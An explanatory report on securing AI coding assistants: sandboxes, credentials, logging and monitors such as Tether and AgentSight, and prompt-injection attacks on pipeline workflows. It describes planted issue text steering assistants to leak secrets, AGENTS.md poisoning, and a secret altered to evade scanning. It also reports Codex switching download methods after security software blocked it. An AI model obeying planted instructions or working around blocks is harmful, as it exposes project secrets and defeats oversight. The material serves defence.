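**Short-lived tokens** limit how long a stolen credential is useful, whereas an ordinary key may keep working for years. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token with fewer rights that lasts only for that session. Rashidi also describes a research system, PORTICO, that grants access for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends.

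**A separate identity** gives the assistant its own account instead of the developer's. The company can then give the assistant fewer rights, cancel its access without locking out the developer, and tell the assistant's actions from the developer's in its records. But someone has to set up and maintain another account for each service. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's, and expects the answer may be a mixture.

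The protection a separate account provides also depends on its permissions. Codex's Windows sandbox runs commands under its own accounts, which makes the network block enforceable. But OpenAI designed these accounts to read the same files as the developer, so they don't keep the developer's secrets private.

### Whether strict limits make people switch them off

Developers have a reason to remove a sandbox that keeps breaking ordinary work. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, its users had to approve nearly every command or give it full access. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of agent misuse, which found that developers often faced a similar choice between unlimited file access and constant approval requests.

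Some ordinary tools fail inside a sandbox. Docker commands are incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and many database programs can't connect through its proxy. *Claude Code Sandbox* (Emanuel, 2026) describes a development team that opened all local sockets, the channels through which programs on one machine communicate, so that Claude Code could run tests. The team accepted the risk because Claude Code would otherwise have to run outside the sandbox more often. Anthropic warns that access to some sockets, such as Docker's, effectively lets a command control the host machine.

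Vendors make similar compromises. Anthropic's Cowork at first ran the whole assistant inside a virtual machine, but the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the harness and local MCP servers outside but kept code execution inside. Anthropic says moving the harness had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. The local servers lost that protection, so administrators now have to decide which to trust.

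But a sandbox can be less annoying than working without one, and the 84% fall in prompts is good evidence for that. If a tool needs one more folder or server, developers can also allow just that and keep the other limits. In auto mode, Claude Code can allow access to a server for a single command, and the permission ends when the command does.

A company can also require the sandbox and turn off the option to retry failed commands outside it. This prevents casual bypasses, but someone has to approve exceptions quickly or developers won't be able to work. Alternatively, the company can give the assistant wide freedom inside a container or virtual machine that holds only a copy of the project and a few limited credentials. The developer gets few interruptions, and a mistake can damage little besides that copy.

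The objection therefore applies mainly to sandboxes that break common tools, and is weak against confinement in general. Even a loosened sandbox can prevent many accidents, although a deliberate attacker may find the opening. The default setting probably matters more than the strictest one available, because many developers will never change it. Codex and Cursor turn on a moderately strict sandbox by default, while Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

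## Logging and monitoring what the assistant does

Even a well-designed sandbox permits some actions that turn out to be harmful, and an approved command can do more than the approver expected. Logs and monitoring help a company discover these problems and limit the damage. Some monitoring software can also block an action based on earlier ones.

### Recording, alerting and blocking

Suppose the stranger's test suite in the failing-test example has read a cloud key and sent it to an outside server. The security team can use a record of the session to find out which key to cancel and what else the assistant touched, though this won't undo the theft. An alert lets the team respond sooner, perhaps in time to cancel the key before the thief uses it. Blocking can stop the theft only before the key is sent, but it can still prevent later actions, such as a second theft.

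What an investigator can learn from a log depends on what the company chose to record before the incident. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent calling a database but leaves out the query and the data that came back. An investigator can see that the agent made the call but can't tell whether it broke a rule. More entries don't help unless they include the details the rule depends on.

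Logs often omit refusals and retries. In one example, an agent tried to send an email, a policy check blocked it, and a person approved a changed version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an investigator can't tell whether it passed the check the first time or followed an attempt to get around it.

The log also needs protection from later changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, recommends tamper-proof storage and cryptographic signing. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. A digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. Nian and colleagues report that checking each tool call against a policy and writing a signed, chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds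 per call in one system. A model usually takes at least a second to respond, so few developers would notice the delay.

Even a complete, unaltered log can fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic points out that when a planted instruction leads an assistant to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds some delay and doesn't catch everything.

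### Four places to watch from

| Where the monitor sits | What it sees well | What it sees poorly |
|---|---|---|
| In the harness | The developer's request, the approvals and each tool call | What a program does after the harness starts it |
| In a gateway in front of MCP servers | Which tool the assistant used, and on which server | Anything that doesn't pass through the gateway |
| In security software on the computer | Behaviour that resembles a known kind of attack | Why the assistant behaved that way |
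| In the operating system's kernel | Most file accesses, new processes and network connections | What any of them was for |

The harness handles the request, the permission decisions and the tool calls, so its events give the clearest account of what the assistant was trying to do. Claude Code can export these events to a company's monitoring system if the company turns the export on. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't use a separate account in sessions that a developer starts, so the events record the developer as the source of each action. If the company connects with a plain API key or through a cloud provider, the events identify only the installation and the session, and the company has to add the developer's name itself. Claude Code exports only raw events, so the company's system has to detect unusual activity and raise the alert.

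A **gateway** is an intermediary that passes an assistant's requests to MCP servers. Red Hat's version records which tools the assistant called, which servers ran them and where errors arose. A gateway's log can show a request to delete a particular customer's record, whereas monitoring at the kernel might show only encrypted data leaving for a server. But a gateway can't log ordinary shell commands, because they don't pass through it. According to Aptible's *Audit Logging*, the product logs every tool call routed through its gateway, which is the usual coverage.

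A company also needs to find the servers its gateway doesn't cover. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) is guidance for organisations that use MCP in important systems. TechInformed reports that it recommends logging every use of a tool or model and scanning networks for unauthorised MCP servers.

A program makes a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. A monitor in the kernel can therefore follow a script long after the harness has recorded "command succeeded". *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks such effects by marking files and processes. When an assistant's process writes a file, the system marks the file and any process that later reads it. In a test, this revealed a chain of events across several processes that the application's log had missed.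 The system slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. By design, it does not try to infer what a prompt was meant to achieve.

Kernel records are hard to interpret without knowing what the assistant was trying to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that adds a back door to a program because of instructions on a malicious web page. The application's log records that a script ran successfully, and the kernel records a shell writing to a file. Both events also occur in normal programming.

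AgentSight captures the text passing between the harness and the model, then links each model response to system calls that come from the same family of processes, follow within a fraction of a second, or contain the same file names and addresses. A second model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task. In one test attack, the software reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly identified the theft of a system file. This shows that the method can work, but one test is not enough to estimate how often it misses attacks. The monitoring increased running time by 2.9% on average.

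The best evidence for combining records comes from a larger test in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 4,047 sessions of a Claude agent, each with a kernel record and an application record, and trained several kinds of detector on them. Detectors that used both records generally did best, because each record revealed some kinds of attack well that the other revealed poorly. The kernel record was hard to interpret on its own. Even on the most useful measurements, the typical malicious session looked the same as the typical harmless one, and the two groups differed only at the extremes. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and examined each session after it ended, so the results support better alerts and investigations more than live blocking.

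### When an assistant looks like an intruder

Security software looks for behaviour common among attackers, and coding assistants now show some of it. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of data from the security company's Windows customers in June 2026. By number of machines, 56.2% of the cases in which Sophos blocked an assistant's activity involved access to credentials. Sophos also has silent rules, which record activity without blocking it. The largest groups of activity recorded by these rules resembled evading detection (38.5%) and communicating with an attacker's server (34.0%).

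In one case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website. It used a Windows utility that attackers also use for downloads, so Sophos blocked the download. Codex tried several variations and then switched to a second utility, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos notes that changing methods after a failure used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple malicious script, but harmless assistants now do it routinely.

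The percentages describe the alerts, so they don't show how often assistants do these things. Sophos also couldn't establish the purpose of every action. It doesn't recommend exempting assistants from its rules, because decrypting a browser's saved credentials is risky whoever does it.

The security team then has to find out which alerts matter. OpenAI (2026) describes how it does this for its own staff's use of Codex:

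1. The security software on a computer reports that Codex did something unusual.
2. An AI agent that sorts alerts looks up the Codex log for that session. It reads the developer's original request, the tool activity, the approval decisions, the tool results and any decision to allow or block a network connection.
3. The agent gives its analysis to the security team.
4. The team decides whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs a full investigation.

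Someone who saw only the alert for the blocked Python download would suspect an intruder. They could explain it within minutes if a log showed that a developer had asked the assistant to install Python and that several downloads from the official site had then failed. The same alert would be much more worrying if the developer had only asked for a spelling correction.

OpenAI hasn't published how often the sorting agent is right or how much time it saves. The agent also reads tool results, which can contain planted instructions. Anthropic had the same worry about its own agents when staff used Slack to discuss a working attack. Human review reduces the danger, provided reviewers can see the original log as well as the agent's summary.

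Security companies are starting to combine these sources in one product. A preview version of Microsoft's Defender software connects to the harness through hooks and checks the developer's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each result afterwards. Microsoft says Defender can find more than 20 kinds of AI agent on customers' computers, but it launched live blocking for only two, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot for the terminal.

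### What a virtual machine hides

Strong isolation can prevent a security team from monitoring what the assistant does. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and companies evaluating it asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside. The software runs on the host computer, where the whole virtual machine appears as a single process, so it can't detect which files the assistant opens or which programs it starts inside the machine.

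Anthropic instead lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs, which cover user prompts, requests to the model, tool use and errors, according to its documentation. The company acknowledges that retrieving events afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. The logs can help explain a theft, but the security software can't stop one while it is happening if it can't detect it.

Virtual machines are harder to monitor from the host than containers are. A kernel monitor on the host can usually see a container's system calls, because the two share a kernel. To get the same detail from a virtual machine, a company has to put a monitor inside it, keep that monitor updated and protect it from the code it watches. Companies with strict monitoring rules should check what those rules require before they choose a sandbox, because they may not be allowed to use the one with the strongest isolation.

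### Rules that remember earlier steps

Many harmful sequences consist of steps that are harmless alone. An assistant may need to read a settings file that contains a password, and it may need to send a request to an outside website. Sending the request after reading the file could leak the password. A rule that applies to one command at a time can prevent this only by banning one of the two steps altogether.

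Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built a monitor that remembers what has already happened. The team includes researchers from Google DeepMind. Like Caper, the system described earlier that runs a command before deciding whether to keep its effects, Tether works on a temporary copy. But it decides by fixed rules instead of asking a model:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the computer's files. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
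2. It records the system calls that the command makes.
3. It groups them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading. A single upload may involve opening a file, reading it, connecting to a server and sending data.
4. It compares each action with the rules and with labels that it keeps on every file.
5. If the rules permit everything, Tether saves the changes, releases the network request and updates the labels. Otherwise it discards them all.

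The team's example concerns a company that wants to keep its inventory private but lets the assistant upload status reports to an outside site.

| Step | Action | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant uploads the report | Upload | Allowed | Public |
| It copies the inventory into the report | Copy | Allowed | Sensitive |
| It runs the first command again | Upload | Refused | Sensitive |

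The first and third commands are identical, but Tether refuses the third because the copy transferred the inventory's label to the report. If the assistant had passed the data through several temporary files, the label would have stayed with it through each one.

Tether also keeps a label for whatever the model itself has seen. Suppose the labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and the model's label starts at Public. Each time the contents of a file enter the conversation, the label becomes the higher of the two:

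new label = max(old label, file's label)

A rule such as "after reading a secret, no sending to outside addresses" then needs only one test. When the assistant reads the settings file with the password, the model's label rises to Secret, and Tether blocks every later request to an outside address. Files the assistant writes after that also get the label. Copying a file doesn't raise the model's label, because the contents never enter the conversation.

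Under this rule, a single careless read can end the assistant's outside access for the rest of the session. The team's policy has no action that lowers the model's label, although the researchers say one would be easy to add. The policy they tested is even stricter and doesn't let the model read anything labelled Secret.

The researchers wrote the policy in the proof system Lean and proved, for instance, that no permitted sequence of actions can send secret data beyond the local network. But the proof covers the grouped actions, so it holds only if Tether translates system calls into those actions correctly. To test the translation, the team had another model try to get past the monitor. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the team fixed the gaps it had exposed.

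### How far Tether's results reach

The main test replayed recorded coding sessions from two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attacks stopped | Harmless sessions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

The 100% detection rate applies only to sessions whose actions Tether can model. It has no defence against an attack that depends purely on meaning, such as harmful code written into a file the assistant may edit. The researchers found that 28.2% of sessions in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second would need a language model to understand their content. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, used background processes or databases, which Tether can't follow data through. It could intercept these actions, but would have to block them or ask the user. The false alarm rates in the table don't include the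 harmless work this would interrupt.

Two other choices probably make the results look too good. The team used sessions from the benchmarks to adjust its policy until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so the policy could raise more false alarms on an unfamiliar project. The sessions were also recordings, so the assistant couldn't respond to a refusal by trying something else.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 57 flagged actions that many administrators would want to know about. Fifty were edits to protected files that nobody had asked for, and seven were connections to outside sites that the task didn't mention. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive files, typically during broad searches that opened every file in a folder. Tether assumed that the assistant had read the sensitive files, because system calls don't show whether it used their contents.

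With its default rules, Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped 91.6% of attacks and 9.7% of harmless sessions in the same set. The comparison leaves out attacks that can be recognized only by their meaning, where a reviewing model has its best chance of outperforming Tether. Tether is therefore strong evidence for tracking data with fixed rules, but not for replacing the reviewer. It is still a prototype. Its method of recording system calls is slow, and it can inspect encrypted web traffic only for the test servers the team set up.

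### The privacy cost of a useful log

OpenAI's method depends on knowing what the developer asked for, and the sample settings OpenAI published turn on prompt logging. Anthropic says that, by default, the events Claude Code exports include the length of each prompt and response but not the text. They also leave out the details of tool calls, so an investigator can see that a shell command ran but not what it was.

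Developers have good reasons to prefer that default. A prompt may contain a customer's data, a pasted password, a complaint about a colleague or a question the developer would be embarrassed to ask a manager. Tool details can be just as sensitive, because a command may include a key. A full log gathers all this in one place, so a thief who gets into it may learn more than from any single laptop. Thieves have already stolen customers' stored prompts from Together AI. Anthropic advises companies to log tool details only if they have approved the receiving system to hold such content.

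The same records can serve purposes other than security. OpenAI uses its logs to study how its staff are adopting Codex, which seems harmless, but another employer could use similar logs to judge individual developers. Developers who expect that may move their work to a tool the company can't monitor.

Companies can log only part of what an assistant does. Claude Code has separate settings for prompts, responses, tool details and tool contents, so a company could record commands and approvals but leave out the conversation. Administrators need to check each setting, because turning on prompt logging also turns on response logging unless they switch the latter off. Defaults differ even between products from the same vendor. Niemi, writing for the log-analysis company Elastic, notes that Cowork's export includes full details automatically.

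A reasonable compromise is to keep commands and approval decisions for a long time, but keep prompts for only a few weeks, in a separate store that only investigators can open. The company should tell developers what it records. It will still lose some evidence if it learns of a theft after deleting the prompts.

### Observing before blocking

A new blocking rule can interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If a company runs 200 harmless sessions a day, a monitor with Tether's 5.0% false alarm rate would stop about 10 of them. Microsoft therefore recommends starting Defender in audit mode, which raises alerts but lets the actions continue, and switching to blocking after checking that the alerts are accurate.

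During this period the team can find out which ordinary tasks trigger the rule and adjust it. Sophos had to do this with a rule more than five years old. It wrote the rule to catch attackers who disguised their commands, but assistants now format some of their commands in a similar way.

Audit mode offers no protection, so a team should set an end date for it. The team can also block a few actions from the first day, such as sending a file labelled secret to an unknown address, where a false alarm does much less harm than a miss.

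A trial with no alerts doesn't prove that a rule catches attacks, because there may have been none. The team has to run harmless imitations of attacks to measure the miss rate. Audit mode also can't show how an assistant reacts to being blocked. Codex tried another download method each time it was blocked, and a rule that looked fine in audit mode might lead an assistant to look for workarounds in the same way. Turning on blocking for a small group of developers first would show this before it affects everyone.

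## Assistants in build pipelines and hosted cloud environments

An assistant in a build pipeline may finish its job before anyone can act on an alert, and nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. The harness therefore has to rely on fixed rules or an automated reviewer, and the job's tokens and network access determine how much harm a wrong decision can do. Hosted cloud environments have the same problem, but vendors control more of the set-up there and have built in more protection.

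### How a stranger can start the assistant

On GitHub, a workflow file determines which jobs run and which events start them. A project might use one to have an assistant sort new bug reports:

1. A stranger opens an issue.
2. GitHub starts a job on a temporary machine, with a copy of the repository and whatever tokens the workflow provides.
3. The workflow puts the issue's text into the assistant's prompt.
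4. The assistant reads files, runs commands, and posts a reply or adds a label.

A stranger has now written part of the prompt for an assistant running on a machine that holds the project's secrets. According to Microsoft (2026), these may include cloud credentials, keys to other companies' services, and tokens for publishing packages. A stolen publishing token could do the most damage, because the thief could release a malicious version to everyone who uses the package.

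Whether a job receives secrets depends on the event that started it. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* explains that a job started by a proposed change from a fork, a stranger's own copy of the repository, normally runs without secrets, while a job started by a new issue or comment receives them. That made sense when only code could do harm, but an assistant may follow instructions in the text of an issue or comment.

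Vendors package their assistants as ready-made pipeline steps, which GitHub calls actions. Wiz, a security company, found Claude Code's action in more than 12,000 public workflows and Gemini CLI's in more than 1,000. By default, only people and bots with write access to the repository can trigger the Claude Code and Codex actions. Gemini CLI's action has no such check, so the workflow's author has to add one.

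Both built-in checks have an optional setting that admits bots, but they recognised bots by name alone, so an outsider could create a bot that passed. After Wiz reported this, OpenAI added a more specific setting for trusted bots, and Anthropic clarified its documentation.

### What Novee found in three vendors' workflows

Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own repositories, using the vendors' default configurations. He presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Each attack began with a planted instruction and succeeded through a different weakness in the harness or workflow.

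**Claude Code published output by default.** The harness approved commands because they looked safe, and the workflow then posted their output publicly. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes three flaws found by the researcher Meged, who found the second and third after Anthropic had fixed the one before. In the first, the harness's 23 checks did not correctly account for how a command would interpret one of its options, which let an attacker run code. Anthropic then removed the assistant's access to the shell. Meged next got secrets out through read commands that needed no approval, and finally through an approved website.

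OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a flaw that let Claude Code's web-fetching tool open any page on Hugging Face without asking for permission. Anyone can publish on the site, so this included pages an attacker controlled. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163.

OSV gives this flaw a severity of 6.0 (medium), while Intruder also lists a score of 9.1 (critical) on an older version of the scale. The lower score is based on an attack that needs particular conditions and some user involvement. The higher score is based on one that needs neither, which is closer to the situation in an unattended pipeline.

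**Gemini CLI did not enforce a configured restriction.** Meged used the settings that Google recommended for workflows that read strangers' text, so an operator who had followed the instructions was still exposed. Google's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has the maximum severity of 10.0. An attacker needed no privileges and no action by a user, and the damage could spread beyond Gemini CLI itself. The advisory covers two flaws:

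- When Gemini CLI ran without a user, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded its settings. A stranger's proposed change could include settings that ran the stranger's code.
- In the mode that approves every action, it ignored detailed limits on which commands the assistant could run. An operator who had allowed one harmless command had in fact allowed all of them.

Version 0.39.1 enforces the list of allowed commands in that mode and trusts a folder only if the operator marks it as trusted. Google accepted that this would break some existing pipelines. The operator can restore trust with a single setting, which the advisory recommends for workflows with trusted input. It also recommends the setting for workflows with untrusted input, but only after the operator has hardened them. The protection therefore depends on whether the operator does that hardening or just adds the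 setting to get the pipeline working again.

Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that the security vendor Aikido had already found a weakness of this general kind in the same repository, and that Google had fixed it within four days.

**Codex trusted a file from an earlier run.** OpenAI used Codex to find duplicate issues in its repository, in a workflow that ran it twice in the same folder. An attacker could file an issue that made the first run write an AGENTS.md file, which Codex's sandbox doesn't protect, as noted earlier. The second, more privileged run then loaded that file as standing instructions. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and, according to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

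SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in over 100 public repositories. That number is small compared with the 12,000 workflows that use Claude Code's action, but it excludes private repositories.

### Whether the model or the harness was at fault

Meged told Help Net Security that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism". In his view, the flaws lay in how the harness made and passed on decisions about trust. An early stage marked something as safe, and a later stage relied on that mark in a situation where it no longer held. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless until its output goes to a public page. He recommends checking again when the harness uses the result.

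In response, Google changed when its product trusts a folder, OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow, and Anthropic fixed each flaw and paid Meged a bounty for it. Meged says each of Anthropic's fixes moved the boundary and showed him where to look next, though he doesn't consider them careless. He also thinks paying for flaws one at a time encourages a company to treat each as closed while the underlying weakness remains.

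Novee sells security testing and so benefits from this argument, but Microsoft found independent support for it. In April 2026 its researchers reported another flaw in Claude Code's action, which had different rules for each tool. Shell commands ran in a sandbox without access to the job's secrets, but the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could read them, so an attacker needed only that tool. The researchers used a planted instruction to make the assistant reveal the project's Anthropic key in an altered form that GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise. Anthropic fixed the flaw within a week by blocking the file-reading tool from certain system files.

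The model's ability to ignore planted text still matters, because none of these attacks would have started if the assistant had ignored it. But strangers can make many attempts on a public project, and a harness that keeps secrets away from the assistant protects those secrets even if the model follows the planted text.

### What hosted services keep out of reach

A hosted assistant can't reach the developer's laptop, but it still has the repository and any network access or credentials the service provides. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how a Codex cloud task runs:

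1. The service creates a container and copies the repository into it.
2. A set-up script installs the project's packages. It has internet access and any secrets the developer has configured.
3. The service removes those secrets and applies the network setting for the rest of the task, which is off by default.
4. The assistant edits files and runs commands and tests.
5. The developer sees the changed lines and can turn them into a proposed change.

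If the developer in the failing-test example used this service, the stranger's malicious test would run in the fourth step, with no login key to steal and no internet access. A malicious package would be more dangerous because it could run code as it installs in the second step, when both the secrets and the internet are available. The service may also reuse the prepared container for up to 12 hours. For business customers, everyone who uses that environment shares the container, so anything the package left behind could affect a colleague's task.

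A developer can give the assistant internet access, restrict it to chosen domains, and block all requests except those meant for reading. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that without such limits, an instruction planted in an issue could make the assistant send code to an attacker. Allowing only read requests is sensible but not enough, since Meged's last attack on Claude Code extracted secrets without writing anything.

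Claude Code's cloud service handles secrets in the opposite way to Codex. According to Anthropic, the assistant can use the stored keys, called network secrets, but the set-up script can't. A proxy adds the key to a request after it leaves the virtual machine. As with masked keys, this prevents theft but not misuse, whereas in Codex the assistant can't use the secret at all. The proxy doesn't protect ordinary environment variables.

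A second proxy keeps the developer's GitHub credentials outside the machine. When Anthropic launched the service in October 2025, it said this proxy allowed uploads only to the session's configured branch. According to the current documentation, the proxy rejects branch deletions and uploads of anything other than a branch, but it doesn't restrict which branches the assistant can update. A team that wants to protect its main branch has to do so on GitHub.

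New Claude environments can reach package registries and a long list of other approved domains. The list includes Amazon's cloud domains, where any customer, including a thief, can rent storage, so it limits accidents better than deliberate theft. The list doesn't apply to traffic to GitHub or MCP connectors. Anthropic also warns that data may leave through Anthropic's own service even when network access is off. Files left Claude Cowork by this kind of route.

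GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has a firewall with a similar list of approved sites. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed change, with the blocked address and the command that made the request. But GitHub says that the firewall covers only programs the agent starts through its command tool, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

| | Codex cloud | Claude Code on the web | Copilot cloud agent |
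|---|---|---|---|
| **Default network access while it works** | None | Package registries and other approved domains | Package registries and other approved hosts |
| **What that limit doesn't cover** | The set-up script | GitHub, MCP connectors and Anthropic's own service | MCP servers and set-up steps |
| **Secrets the customer stores** | Available only during set-up | Added to requests outside the machine | Only those the customer assigns to the agent |
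| **What happens to the finished work** | The developer reviews it and may propose the change | The assistant uploads a branch for review | The assistant drafts a proposed change, and a person reviews and merges it |

### When the build is itself a run

An assistant that works in a build pipeline reads text written by strangers and runs commands during the build. A scan in the same pipeline might find a flaw in the code the assistant wrote, but it can't stop the assistant from posting an access token in a comment, so the pipeline needs its own runtime controls.

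Copilot's cloud agent combines controls on the run with checks on the code the agent writes. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that the agent runs in a sandbox on GitHub Actions, the same service that runs ordinary builds. A firewall and a limit to a single branch restrict it further. Before the agent finishes, GitHub checks its code with static analysis, looks up new packages in a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, scans for secrets, and has a second AI tool review the work. The agent then tries to fix any problems these checks find.

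By default, GitHub doesn't run a project's workflows on the agent's proposed change until someone with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run. This prevents code that nobody has read from running with the pipeline's privileges. Teams can turn this approval off to save time, but they then lose the only human check before the code runs.

An assistant's output can also start other automated jobs. Claude Code's cloud service can watch a proposed change and reply to reviewers' comments from the developer's GitHub account. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger workflows that run in response to comments, including ones that deploy software. A workflow that checks only whether the commenter has write access would probably accept the reply, because the account belongs to a trusted developer.

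Configuration checks are harder in a pipeline too. A developer on a laptop decides whether to trust a folder when they open it, but a pipeline operator has to decide in advance for every later run, including runs on proposed changes that nobody has seen yet. Granting trust in advance is safe only if the workflow never loads settings from a stranger's version of the project.

### Controls for unattended runs

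The simplest control is to limit who can trigger a run and whose text the assistant reads. Copilot's cloud agent accepts tasks only from people with write access to the repository, and GitHub withholds everyone else's comments from it. GitHub also removes hidden text. Removing it stopped every attack Nakibly and Babo replayed, but does nothing about visible instructions.

A public project that uses an assistant to sort bug reports has to let it read text from strangers. For such cases, Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which allows an assistant at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An assistant that reads strangers' issues and posts replies already has two of these, so it should have no access to secrets or sensitive systems.

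That is difficult because the harness needs a key to call the model, and Microsoft's researchers obtained that key. A proxy outside the job can hold it instead. OpenAI gives similar advice for other companies' credentials in its agent service, where an intermediary adds them to approved requests. If the key has to stay in the job, the team can watch for unusual use and give each workflow a different key, so that it can cancel one without stopping the other workflows.

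**Read-only tokens** limit what a hijacked assistant can change. Many jobs, such as reviewing code or answering a question about it, don't need write access to the repository. OpenAI's *Codex* describes a mode for pipelines in which the assistant can only read files and never asks for approval. The team also has to check what earlier steps in the job left on the machine, because a read-only repository token doesn't protect credentials stored there. Wiz found that common login steps for cloud services write credentials to ordinary files, which the models it tested guarded less carefully than the pipeline's named secrets.

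When a task does need write access, the team can use **separate jobs for reading and writing**. For the issue-sorting assistant, this could work as follows:

1. The first job gives the assistant the issue and a read-only copy of the code, with no project secrets.
2. The assistant returns one word, the label it recommends.
3. A second job, on another machine, runs a short ordinary program that compares the word with a fixed list of labels.
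4. If the word is on the list, the program adds the label, using a token that can do nothing else.

A planted instruction could still produce the wrong label, but nothing worse could pass between the jobs. The separation would be much weaker if the jobs shared a folder, as in OpenAI's old workflow, or if the second job gave the first job's text to another, more privileged assistant. Code is harder to pass safely than a label because no short list covers every acceptable change, so someone has to review the code.

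**Human merging** provides that review. Microsoft found a planted issue in a copy of a major documentation project, where it believes an attacker was testing the method. The issue looked like a feature request, and an AI bot responded by adding hidden malicious code to a page and proposing the change. If a maintainer or an automatic rule had merged the change and the page had been published, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Projects that merge their assistant's changes automatically lose this review. People who merge changes need to read the changed lines themselves, because the same hijacked assistant may have written the description.

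## What checks before a run and checks during it can each catch

A build pipeline needs both code scans and limits on the assistant, because each works from information the other lacks. A build-time check examines an artifact, such as a program, a settings file or a skill, and has to predict what will happen every time someone uses it. A runtime control has access to the real inputs and commands of a single run so far, but has no information about later steps or what would have happened with different inputs.

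### Why no scanner can predict every run

Suppose a company wants a scanner that reads any program and always answers correctly whether that program will ever delete the customer database. Nobody can build one, for the following reason:

1. Take any program, P.
2. Write a new program that runs P sealed off from the database and, if P ever finishes, deletes the database.
3. The new program deletes the database only if P finishes. A perfect scanner would therefore also reveal whether P finishes or runs forever.
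4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the perfect scanner cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this result to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. It doesn't apply to questions about how a program is written, such as whether it contains a certain command.

Scanners can still be useful if they are allowed to reject some good programs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give the example of a rule that every program must eventually finish. No scanner can enforce exactly that rule, but a scanner can accept only programs that finish within 100 steps. It never accepts a program that runs forever, but it also rejects every good program that needs more than 100 steps.

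*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) takes a similar approach to skills. If its scanner finds no violation, this proves, within a simplified model of the code, that the skill's code stays within the capabilities the skill declares. The matching guarantee at runtime is so far only a design.

A skill's effects are especially hard to predict because its instructions are partly in English and the model chooses which commands to run. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, recorded 144 commands that an assistant ran while following the instructions of 39 real skills. Only two appeared word for word in the instructions, and 50 (34.7%) had a kind of effect that none of the skill's code examples had. These effects were never more severe than the documented ones, but the test included no attacker. The researchers work for Pheo, which makes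 a runtime gate, so the finding favours their product.

Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on who installs the skill. Taneja and Weber found 705 skills that told the assistant to download a script and run it immediately. Three scanners and the marketplace's own reviewing model had all rated them clean. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. The skills were not malicious, but a bank might forbid that action while a start-up allows it. A marketplace can't apply a rule that differs between its customers, so each company has to apply its own, either in a scan before installation or in a control that acts when the assistant tries to run the script.

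### Why a monitor can't judge what hasn't happened yet

A monitor follows a program's steps and intervenes when the next one would break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen, so every violation occurs at a definite step.

One of his examples, a rule against sending messages after reading a file, needs a monitor that keeps a record of earlier steps, as Tether does. Taneja and Weber's gate keeps no such record and checks each command separately. It stopped all 23 attempts by an assistant to act without the approval that the company's rules required. But when they split a download-and-run action across several commands, the gate missed all three test cases because no single command was dangerous.

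Remembering past actions doesn't help a monitor enforce rules about what must happen later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the assistant requests the payment, the monitor can't know whether the confirmation will come. If it refuses, it blocks runs that would have sent the confirmation. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, it can't take the money back. The same problem arises when an assistant turns off a safety check and is supposed to turn it on again later.

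A deadline makes such a rule checkable, because the monitor can detect when time has run out. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A missed deadline belongs in the second group because the monitor can't stop time from passing, so it may only be able to raise an alarm.

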